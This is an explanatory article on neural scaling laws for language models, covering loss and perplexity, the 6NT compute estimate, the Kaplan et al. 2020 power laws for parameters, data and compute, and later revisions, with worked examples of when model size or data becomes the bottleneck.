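# Neural scaling laws for data, parameters and training steps, and what happens when one of them is the bottleneck

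## What are loss, training resources and power laws?

Neural scaling laws are empirical rules that relate how well a neural network performs to the resources used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers so that the program does its task better. The error falls in a regular way with a bigger network, more training data or longer training. When both axes are logarithmic, the measurements lie close to a straight line, sometimes over many factors of ten. Each line holds only while the other resources are plentiful. If there is too little data, making the network bigger soon stops helping, and the same is true of adding data when the network is small.

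Most of this research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. This loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

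Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the blue cup", and for the last four words the model gave "into" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8, "blue" 0.1 and "cup" 0.25. The scores are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39, and the loss over the four words is their average, 1.15 nats per token. Half of the total comes from "blue", which is hard to predict from the words before it.

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in an even choice among 3.2 tokens. Loss is therefore the log of perplexity, and recent writing uses "loss" and "log-perplexity" interchangeably. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. He also treats good prediction and good compression as equivalent, an idea due to Claude Shannon. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token of probability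 p, so the four words above would take 6.6 bits to store.

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Developers use held-out text, which the model never saw in training, and they must use the same text for every model they want to compare. Cotra and Denain (2026) could put 13 OpenAI models on one chart in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* because OpenAI had scored them all on the same held-out set, drawn from its own codebase. Loss also depends on the model's vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) expected a change of vocabulary to multiply every loss by the same factor in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper at the centre of this subject. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have had a loss of 10.8 nats.

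### Parameters, tokens and steps

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many it has. Papers differ on whether N should include the embedding parameters, which form a lookup table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because this gave cleaner trends. The choice matters mainly for small models. In their network of 48 layers and width 1,600, the embedding table adds about 80 million parameters to roughly 1.5 billion. In a network of two layers and width 128, the table has about sixteen times as many parameters as the rest of the network.

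The dataset size, D, is the number of distinct tokens available for training. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of B tokens, works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss on that batch, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. Over S steps, it processes T = B × S tokens. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so T equals D after one epoch and is larger after more.

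In the standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues, each batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and training lasted 250,000 steps, so T was about 131 billion. Their training set had about 22 billion tokens, so each run went through it nearly six times. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, described an unnamed language model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens (D) 164 times, which makes T about 10 trillion.

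A network that sees the same text repeatedly can overfit, meaning that it learns peculiarities of that text, or even memorises passages, in ways that don't help with new text. The loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on held-out text levels off and then rises. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending the run when the held-out loss stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues did this whenever they measured the effect of a small dataset, which kept them from confusing the harm of having little data with the harm of training on it for too long. When they cut their dataset by a factor of 1,024, to around 20 million tokens, an epoch lasted only 40 steps and overfitting set in very early.

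### Why compute is about 6NT

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and it can be estimated from N and T. Most parameters are entries in matrices. For each token, the computer multiplies each of these parameters by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The forward pass, which turns text into probabilities, therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

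Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online book, shows why this costs twice as much. Write one layer as Y = XW, where X holds p incoming numbers for each of t tokens and W is a matrix of p × m parameters. Computing Y takes 2tpm operations. The backward pass starts from G, the derivative of the loss with respect to Y, and needs two more products of the same size:

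- XᵀG, which gives the change to make in W;
- GWᵀ, which carries the derivative back to the layer before.

Each takes 2tpm operations. Forward and backward together come to 6tpm, and pm is the number of parameters in W. Adding up all the layers and all the tokens gives

C ≈ 6NT = 6NBS.

A model of 1.5 billion parameters on the 131-billion-token schedule above would need about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

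The estimate is approximate. Epoch AI points out that the first layer's backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass, because no layer comes before it. The count also ignores attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares each token with others in its context. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention takes as much compute as everything else only when the context is eight times as long as the network is wide, or about 64,000 tokens at a width of 8,000. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N has to be the number of parameters that a token uses. The European Commission still offers the formula to companies that need to know whether a model crosses a regulatory compute threshold, and accepts estimates within 30%. The Commission writes D for the number of tokens,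 but it counts repeats, so its D is the T used here.

### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation of the form

L = a / x^α,

where x is a resource, a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Multiply x by any factor k and L shrinks by the factor k^α, wherever you started. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples.

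Each equal percentage reduction in loss therefore requires multiplying the resource by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, and 2^0.076 is about 1.05, so doubling N reduces the loss by about 5%. Going from one billion parameters to two billion gives one such reduction, the next requires four billion, and the one after that requires eight billion. Adding one billion parameters to 99 billion reduces the loss by less than 0.1%.

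The loss can't fall to zero this way, because text is partly unpredictable. Many adjectives could have stood before "cup", and no amount of training would have revealed which one the writer would choose. The irreducible loss, E, is what would remain with unlimited parameters, data and training, and putting it into the equation gives

L = E + a / x^α.

The power law applies only to the reducible part of the loss, L − E. In a hypothetical case where E is 1 nat and the exponent is about 0.3, every tenfold increase in x halves L − E.

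| Resource x | Reducible loss | Total loss | Total, relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.90 |

The reducible loss makes a straight line on a log-log plot, but the total loss curve flattens, with a slope of −α(L − E)/L at each point. The slope is −0.2 in the first row and −0.06 in the fourth, though α is the same in both. A straight line fitted to the total loss would therefore give an exponent that is too small and that depends on which rows were measured. The flattening is hard to see when the loss is far above E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws without a constant, while noting that the curves must flatten eventually because language has entropy. E is difficult to estimate, and the published values differ.

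### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

"Diminishing returns" from scaling can mean two things. The first is the gradual shrinking of gains built into every power law. Each doubling of a resource removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, but less of that loss remains each time, so the absolute gain shrinks while the amount of the resource needed doubles. The reducible loss still follows a straight line on a log-log plot, so a developer can roughly predict the gain from another doubling.

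"Diminishing returns" can also mean the flattening caused by a bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they write that performance enters "a regime of diminishing returns" if N or D stays fixed while the other grows. Each doubling of the growing quantity then removes a smaller fraction of the loss than the last, and eventually almost none.

On a plot, this flattening looks just like the approach to the irreducible loss. In the table above, let x be the number of parameters, and suppose that the constant of 1 nat is made up of 0.7 nats from unpredictable text and 0.3 nats of extra loss because the dataset is too small. Enlarging the model alone would give the same totals, approaching 1 nat. If the same models were trained on more data, their loss would level off at a lower value, which would approach 0.7 nats as the dataset grew.

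### Measurements before 2020

Nearly two decades before the OpenAI paper, Banko and Brill (2001) varied the amount of data in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They were working on a grammar checker at Microsoft and wondered whether to improve their algorithms or train the existing ones on more text. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so labelled examples were free. They trained four simple learning methods on between one million and one billion words, up to a thousand times more than the largest corpus previously used for the problem. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of corpus size, and the programs also had to store more as the corpus grew. For "then" and "than", going from a million words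 to a billion cut the error from 3.8% to 1.2%.

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it stops at 100%. A power law in the error can continue indefinitely, and *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) interprets the older curves as power laws of this kind. The team's own experiments, at Baidu, used about 50 years of GPU time. They took subsets of each training set, each roughly twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. They then plotted the best error against the amount of data and found power laws in all four fields they tried. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

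| Task (measure of error) | Exponent for data | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by word (cross-entropy) | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |
| Language, by character (cross-entropy) | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Translation (token error) | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Speech (character error) | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Images (cross-entropy) | 0.35 | 22% | 7 times |

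The measures of error differ, so the rows are only loosely comparable, and the 39,000 is extrapolated far beyond the 400-fold range of data it is based on. Still, every exponent is well below the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had predicted. Error fell most slowly for language. Better designs didn't change the steepness of the curves. Two quite different kinds of network for word prediction had almost the same exponent, and a change of training algorithm lowered the curve for character prediction by about 5% without changing its slope.

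Hestness and colleagues also found that error stops following the straight line when the dataset or the model is too small. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, image networks did no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, at a loss of about 6.9 nats. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Model size was the bottleneck, since a larger model kept improving with the same recordings. No real task in the study reached its irreducible error. When large runs drifted above the trend, the team took it as a sign of poor settings and tuned them further. This often brought the error back to the line, but it also makes a straight line easier to find, so the results call for some caution.

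Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied data and model size together. On six image datasets and three language datasets they trained a grid of combinations, 42 to 49 for each dataset, and left all the other settings alone. Whichever resource they increased, the error fell as a power law and then saturated at a level set by the other one. A single equation described both effects:

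error = a / D^α + b / N^β + E.

They put this inside another function to cover the region where a model does no better than random guessing, and they didn't claim that the form was the true one. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its predictions of the error in larger runs were off by less than 5% on average. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, and the equation has no term for the length of training. Kaplan and colleagues added one the next year, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

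## How does loss fall when only one resource is scarce?

To isolate the effect of one resource, an experimenter has to supply the others in excess. In results published on 23 January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues did this for parameters, data and compute, and found that the loss fell as a power law in each case.

### The experiments

Their text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit by October 2018. Each link needed at least 3 karma (Reddit's measure of approval), a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading. The collection contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web.

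The models were transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. A transformer is a stack of layers, and its width is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the standard design,

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

This formula gives 768 parameters for a single layer of width 8 and about 1.5 billion for 48 layers of width 1,600. Training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection. Most runs followed the 250,000-step schedule described earlier. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then declined to zero.

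### Three laws

For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had nearly converged, meaning that further training would hardly have lowered the loss. Only the very largest models showed any hint of overfitting, so the dataset was close enough to unlimited. The result was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

The fit excluded single-layer networks and the largest models, which hadn't fully converged, but including them changed the constants only slightly. A power law fitted clearly better than a logarithm. The formula gives a loss of 4.0 nats for a model with one million parameters and 2.3 nats for one with 1.5 billion. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 55 and 10, equivalent to an even choice among that many tokens.

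For the data law, they took one large network, with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, and trained it on subsets of WebText2 with early stopping. This gave

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

The data law has the narrowest evidence of the three. Kaplan and colleagues report it over a little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for parameters, and they tested it on a single network of about 700 million parameters. Extrapolated to 22 billion tokens, the data law gives a loss of 2.10 nats, but the parameter law gives 2.44 for a network of that size even with unlimited data. The network's size would therefore have been the bottleneck, and testing the data law at 22 billion tokens would have required a larger network.

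Compute needed a different procedure, because a fixed amount of it can pay for a long run of a small model or a short run of a large one. With C operations and batches of B tokens, a model of N parameters can train for C/(6NB) steps. The team looked up the loss of every model at that point in its run and kept the lowest. This gave an exponent of 0.057, but all the runs had used the same batch size, which wasted compute. They therefore estimated C_min, the compute that would have reached the same loss with much smaller batches, and found

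L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050,

with C_min in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. They recommended this version for predictions. It assumes plenty of data and the best model size for each budget.

Each large constant is the amount of the resource at which the formula would give a loss of 1 nat. Its value depends on the vocabulary, so it has no deep meaning. The exponent α determines how much more of the resource an improvement takes. Cutting the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)^(1/α) times as much.

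| Scarce resource | Exponent | Loss removed by doubling it | Factor for a 10% cut | Factor to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 5.1% | 4.0 | 9,100 |
| Data (D) | 0.095 | 6.4% | 3.0 | 1,500 |
| Compute (C_min) | 0.050 | 3.4% | 8.2 | 1,000,000 |

Compute has the smallest exponent partly because a larger model and the tokens to train it both use compute. The factor of 1,500 for data is an extrapolation, because it is wider than the range of dataset sizes in the experiments. The factors also assume that no other resource is scarce. The paper gives a separate equation in N and D for cases where the model and the dataset are both limited.

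### Depth, width and embeddings

The parameter law would be much less useful if it depended on how the parameters were arranged. To test whether it did, the team held N fixed and traded depth against width. The loss varied by only a few per cent while the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. A 3% gap is small but not trivial, because cutting loss by that much takes about 1.5 times as many parameters under the same law.

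Two later papers separate the effects of width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fitted about 200 measurements from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained many models to find the best balance of size and data. One part of the loss fell roughly as 1/width and another roughly as 1/depth. From similar fits, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) calculated that the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. It estimates that any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss. The 48-layer network above has a ratio of 33, well inside that range, while the 6-layer network has a ratio of 715, which is extreme enough for shape to matter.

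Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth might matter little if deep transformers behave like collections of shallower ones. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in trained models, where most middle layers change a token's internal representation by similar small amounts, and each change is smaller in deeper networks. They think the layers make partly independent errors that average out.

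Changing the kind of network can still affect the loss. The 2020 experiments included LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

The parameter law was also clean only when the embedding table was left out of the parameter count. When the team counted the table, networks with different numbers of layers followed different curves. At the same total size, a shallow network is wider and so has a larger table, which leaves fewer parameters for its layers. Without the table, all the networks followed the same curve except those with a single layer or extreme shapes.

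Researchers still disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. *Predictable Scale* (2025) compared both methods by fitting laws to smaller models and predicting the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Leaving out the embeddings made the error more than four times smaller. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend counting all parameters, because leaving out the embeddings bends the curves for small models. In the Chinchilla designs, the embedding table accounts for half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million.

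Part of the trouble comes from the compute estimate. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, takes a lot. The two can share the same parameters, and the 2020 paper left both out of its estimate. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that leaving out the output layer undercounts compute by about 10% for their larger models and about 90% for their smallest. They count the output layer and leave out the lookup table, which seems a reasonable compromise. Vocabulary size also has its own effect. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) found that the best vocabulary size grows with the compute budget.

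### Loss on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages popular with Reddit users, and also tested them on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Loss on this other text was higher than on WebText2, but it fell with model size at almost the same rate, and the gap grew only very slowly. A model's loss on the other text depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2 test pages. A large model partway through training did about as well on the other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss.

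Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested this on a wider range of text. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of them ordinary web text and one entirely computer code, and related the losses by

L_other = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_other.

Here E_train is the irreducible loss on the training text, and E_other is the lowest loss a model could reach on the other text by training on the first. If K and κ are both 1, the two losses differ by a constant, which is roughly the pattern in the 2020 paper. Many pairs of datasets had κ close to 1, but from web text to code κ was clearly above 1, so each further improvement on English brought a smaller improvement on code. E_other could also be well above the loss a model would reach by training directly on the other text.

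The training text has the most influence on this relation. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models and found that changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to the quite different Mamba, had little effect. The constant offset is therefore a good approximation only for text that resembles the training data.

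### The paper's own caveats

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws, and they wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They were also open about gaps in the experiments:

- They hadn't studied small datasets thoroughly, and their joint equation for N and D fitted poorly at about 20 million tokens.
- To limit overfitting they used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, always at a rate of 10%. They didn't tune this rate or try altering the text to make more training examples, and they thought that better methods could change the results.
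- They had tuned the learning rate, but might have missed other important settings. They also hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs, where these might have helped.
- Their compute estimate, 6NBS, would be unreliable for very long contexts.

The second caveat matters most for the data law. The exponent of 0.095 describes how loss fell with more text under one fixed training recipe, and a recipe that overfits less could reach a lower loss with the same small dataset.

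The laws also can't all hold indefinitely. In the paper's estimate of the best way to allocate compute, the amount of training data grows slowly as compute increases, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The team calculated that this happens at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the parameter and token counts could be off by a factor of ten. They expected the trends to break down at or before that point.

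### What later work kept and revised

The power-law form has held up well. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) examined a grid of 404 training runs by another team, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. They measured the slope of the loss at each point, because a constant floor does not change the slope. If the reducible loss is proportional to 1/N^α, its slope is proportional to 1/N^(α+1). The slope's exponent was about 1.3 for both parameters and tokens, which implies an α of about 0.3.

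That is about four times the exponent for parameters in the 2020 paper and three times the one for data. Other estimates are similar. Pearce and Song give the Chinchilla study's exponents as 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, or 0.35 and 0.37 after a reanalysis by Epoch AI. Liu and Gore argue that the true value of both is one third. These exponents are larger than those in the 2020 paper mainly because these fits include an irreducible loss and the 2020 fits didn't.

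The compute law changed in the same way. The Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 once the floor is subtracted, compared with the earlier 0.057. To test whether these values conflict, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, left out the embeddings, and fitted a law without a floor. This gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, so most of the apparent conflict comes from the method of analysis.

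Training settings also had some effect. The 3,000-step warmup used 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup and tuned the other settings, each change cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but had little effect at larger ones. The loss of their tuned models approached a floor with an exponent of about 0.1. Even so, their final curve nearly coincided with their reproduction of the 2020 curve, because two errors in the earlier curve almost cancelled. The poor settings had raised the loss of small models, while leaving out the output layer had understated the compute those models used.

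So the old formulas describe the loss quite well over the range of the original experiments, but they become misleading close to the floor. Under the 2020 law, cutting the loss by 10% always takes four times the parameters. Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla constants puts the floor at 1.82 nats. With those constants and unlimited data, a 10% cut takes 3.7 times the parameters starting from a loss of 2.5 nats, and about 49 times starting from 2.1 nats.

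## What happens when the model grows but the dataset does not, or the reverse?

The parameter law assumes unlimited data and the data law assumes a network of unlimited size, but real projects have neither. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a single equation to all the results. The equation describes how the loss levels off when only the model or only the dataset grows, and it can be used to work out whether model size or data is the bottleneck for a given model.

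### One equation for parameters and data

The equation is

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, and L is the loss with early stopping.

Three principles led the team to this form:

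- A change of vocabulary should multiply every loss by the same factor. N_c and D_c can absorb such a factor. For example, multiplying N_c by 3.5 and D_c by 2.5 raises every loss by 10%.
- The equation should turn into the one-resource laws at its limits. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving L = (N_c/N)^α_N. With an unlimited model the first term vanishes, leaving L = (D_c/D)^α_D.
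- For a fixed model and a very large dataset, the loss should equal its limit plus corrections in whole powers of 1/D, that is, 1/D, 1/D² and so on.

The first two principles leave the form open, because any equation of the type

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/β) + (D_c/D)^(α_D/β)]^β

satisfies them, whatever the value of β. At large D its corrections come in powers of (1/D)^(α_D/β). The simplest way to make these whole powers of 1/D is to set β equal to α_D, which gives the equation above. This is why N and D enter it differently.

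The third principle rests on a sampling argument. A dataset is a random sample of the text that could have been collected, and the variance due to sampling shrinks as 1/D, so the harm it does should shrink at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues called this principle speculative because other sources of noise, such as the finite batch size, might matter more. They justified it mainly by the equation's fit to the data.

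In this equation, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, attributes this dependence to the asymmetry that the third principle requires. In the additive equation that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used, and that the Chinchilla study later adopted for language models, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

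### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens, so D_c/D is 1,800. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N_c/N is 64,000, and raising that to the power 0.738 (α_N/α_D) gives about 3,518. The two terms sum to 5,318, so the predicted loss is 5,318^0.103, or 2.42 nats.

With 10 billion parameters, the first term drops to 643 and the loss to 2.23. With 100 billion, the first term is 118 and the loss is 2.18. The tenfold increase from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.19 nats, but the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.055. The data term stays at 1,800, so the loss cannot fall below 1,800^0.103, or 2.16. Even an infinitely large model trained on this text would do no better than a model with 2.5 billion parameters and unlimited text.

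Loss also levels off when the dataset grows but the model does not. A model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.79 with 1 billion tokens, 2.42 with 10 billion, 2.33 with 100 billion and 2.32 with a trillion. With unlimited data, the loss would still be 2.32. Past 100 billion tokens, more text barely helps this model, although a larger model could still learn a lot from it.

These figures illustrate the equation and are not measurements, and several lie well outside the range of the 2020 experiments.

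### Identifying the bottleneck

The marginal return on a resource is the percentage by which the loss falls when that resource rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. The bottleneck is the resource with the higher marginal return. If the two returns are close, neither resource is much of a bottleneck. If a resource's return is close to zero, adding more of it is nearly pointless.

The equation gives simple formulas for both. Let s be the parameter term's share of the sum in the brackets, which is 3,518/5,318, or 66%, for 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. Differentiating the logarithm of the loss gives

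return on parameters = α_N × s,

return on data = α_D × (1 − s).

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | s | Fall in loss from 1% more parameters | Fall in loss from 1% more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 2.79 | 91% | 0.069% | 0.009% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.42 | 66% | 0.050% | 0.035% |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 2.23 | 26% | 0.020% | 0.076% |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 2.18 | 6% | 0.005% | 0.097% |
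| 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.79 | 16% | 0.012% | 0.086% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.33 | 95% | 0.072% | 0.005% |

With 10 billion tokens, the bottleneck changes from parameters to data at about 1.6 billion parameters. The change is gradual: at 1 billion parameters, adding either parameters or data still helps, while at 100 billion, 1% more data lowers the loss about 20 times as much as 1% more parameters. The models in the first and fifth rows have almost the same loss but opposite bottlenecks, so you can't tell what is limiting a model from its loss alone.

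This equation leaves out the irreducible loss. Including it would shrink both percentages by the same factor and wouldn't change which is larger. The percentages also leave out prices, and 1% more text may cost far more or far less than 1% more parameters. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) derive the rule that, at the best allocation of a fixed budget, an extra dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is spent on parameters, distinct data or longer training.

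Increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Starting from 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 0.19 nats, and ten times the data lowers it by 0.09. Doing both lowers it by 0.42, to 2.00, because each increase relieves the shortage that would have limited the gain from the other.

### The overfitting penalty

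Kaplan and colleagues measured the harm done by a limited dataset by comparing a model's loss with the loss of a model of the same size trained on unlimited data:

δ = L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) − 1.

Dividing the full equation by its unlimited-data limit gives

δ = [1 + (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D) × D_c/D]^α_D − 1.

N and D now appear only in the combination N^(α_N/α_D)/D. With the fitted values this becomes

δ = [1 + 1,170 × N^0.738/D]^0.103 − 1.

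The paper rounds the exponent to 0.74. When the penalty is small, it is about 120 × N^0.738/D, so doubling the dataset halves it.

With 10 billion tokens, the penalty is 4% for 1 billion parameters, 15% for 10 billion and 33% for 100 billion. The loss still falls as the model grows. "Overfitting" here means that larger models fall further short of what they could have done with more text, even though early stopping keeps them from getting worse.

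The penalty stays constant as long as N^0.74/D does. If N grows by a factor of 8, D must grow by a factor of 8^0.74, or about 4.7, which the paper rounds to 5. The share s then stays constant too, so the loss keeps falling at the full rate of the parameter law, by about 15% for each eightfold increase in model size. The theoretical study *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) finds in its own setting too that if model size grows as the right power of dataset size, the loss keeps following a power law and neither becomes a bottleneck.

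Kaplan and colleagues point out that Hestness and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with data growing faster than model size. But Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for each dataset, while the 2020 rule describes how much data is needed to keep the penalty constant.

To turn the rule into a threshold, the team needed to decide what penalty was small enough to ignore. Training the same model again with a different random seed, which changes its starting values, altered the loss by roughly 0.02, and they took this as the cutoff. Setting δ to 0.02 in the formula and rounding gives

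D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.2 billion | 42 |
| 1 billion | 23 billion | 23 |
| 10 billion | 126 billion | 13 |
| 100 billion | 690 billion | 7 |

By this rule, WebText2 was large enough for models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed about 31 billion tokens but had only 22 billion, so its predicted penalty was just under 3%.

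The threshold depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 1% would raise the factor of 5,000 to about 11,000, and a cutoff of 5% would lower it to about 1,900. The factor of 5,000 also assumes that 0.02 is a fraction of the loss. If the loss instead varied by 0.02 nats between random seeds, that variation would be less than 1% of a loss of 2.3, and the factor would be more than twice as large.

### How well the equation holds up

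Kaplan and colleagues used 10% dropout and early stopping throughout. The equation fitted their results very well except at about 20 million tokens, and they suggested that language modelling might work differently with so little text. For the other datasets, the penalty depended almost entirely on N^0.74/D, as the equation predicts.

They also trained models of 300 million parameters on subsets of different sizes. The held-out loss usually followed that of a run with unrestricted data for a while, then diverged from it. The gap between training loss and held-out loss, a common measure of overfitting, was much larger than the increase in held-out loss caused by limited data. That makes sense, because memorising passages lowers the training loss without necessarily raising the held-out loss by as much.

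The joint equation's exponent for data is 0.103, slightly different from the data law's 0.095, probably in part because the data law came from a single network. For a network of that size (about 700 million parameters), the joint equation gives a loss of 3.49 nats at 100 million tokens and 2.81 at 1 billion, almost the same as the data law's 3.50 and 2.82. At 10 billion tokens, the joint equation gives 2.46 and the data law 2.26, because only the joint equation accounts for the network's limited size.

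*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), a later OpenAI paper, found the same kind of flattening in models trained on Python code. The experiment varied model size and dataset size by four orders of magnitude each. When models were trained from scratch on small datasets, increasing their size eventually stopped helping. Models first trained on English text kept improving with size on the same amount of Python, so text of another kind can partly relieve a shortage of data. The 2020 equation fitted the from-scratch runs too poorly to build on. Hernandez and colleagues thought better tuning might have fixed this, since their settings came from work on English, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning-rate warmup did.

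The best recent evidence on whether N and D interact comes from Videau and colleagues. They estimated the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. An additive equation makes it exactly zero. In the grid of 404 runs it was non-zero throughout and mostly negative, meaning that growing both resources together gives an extra benefit, as in the worked example. They then fitted

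L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is 1, this equation reduces to the additive one. For any other k, N and D have the same kind of interaction as in the 2020 equation, where α_D had the role of k. Unlike the 2020 equation, this one includes an irreducible loss and lets the exponents for N and D vary independently.

The additive equation worked well when N and D were balanced, but its errors grew to several per cent where one was far too large for the other. Adding k cut the average error from 1.5% to 0.5% when predicting larger models, and from 2.0% to 0.9% when predicting longer runs on more data. For runs with both a larger model and more data, adding k hardly reduced the error on this grid (2.5% to 2.3%) but reduced it a lot on the team's own grid (5.2% to 0.7%), though that test had only three runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the additive equation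 fitted poorly at extreme values of N and D, and that the version with k better predicted the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The 404 runs used each token only once, so D stood for both the amount of distinct text and the length of training. The runs are good evidence of an interaction, but they don't directly test the 2020 penalty, because that penalty concerns models trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

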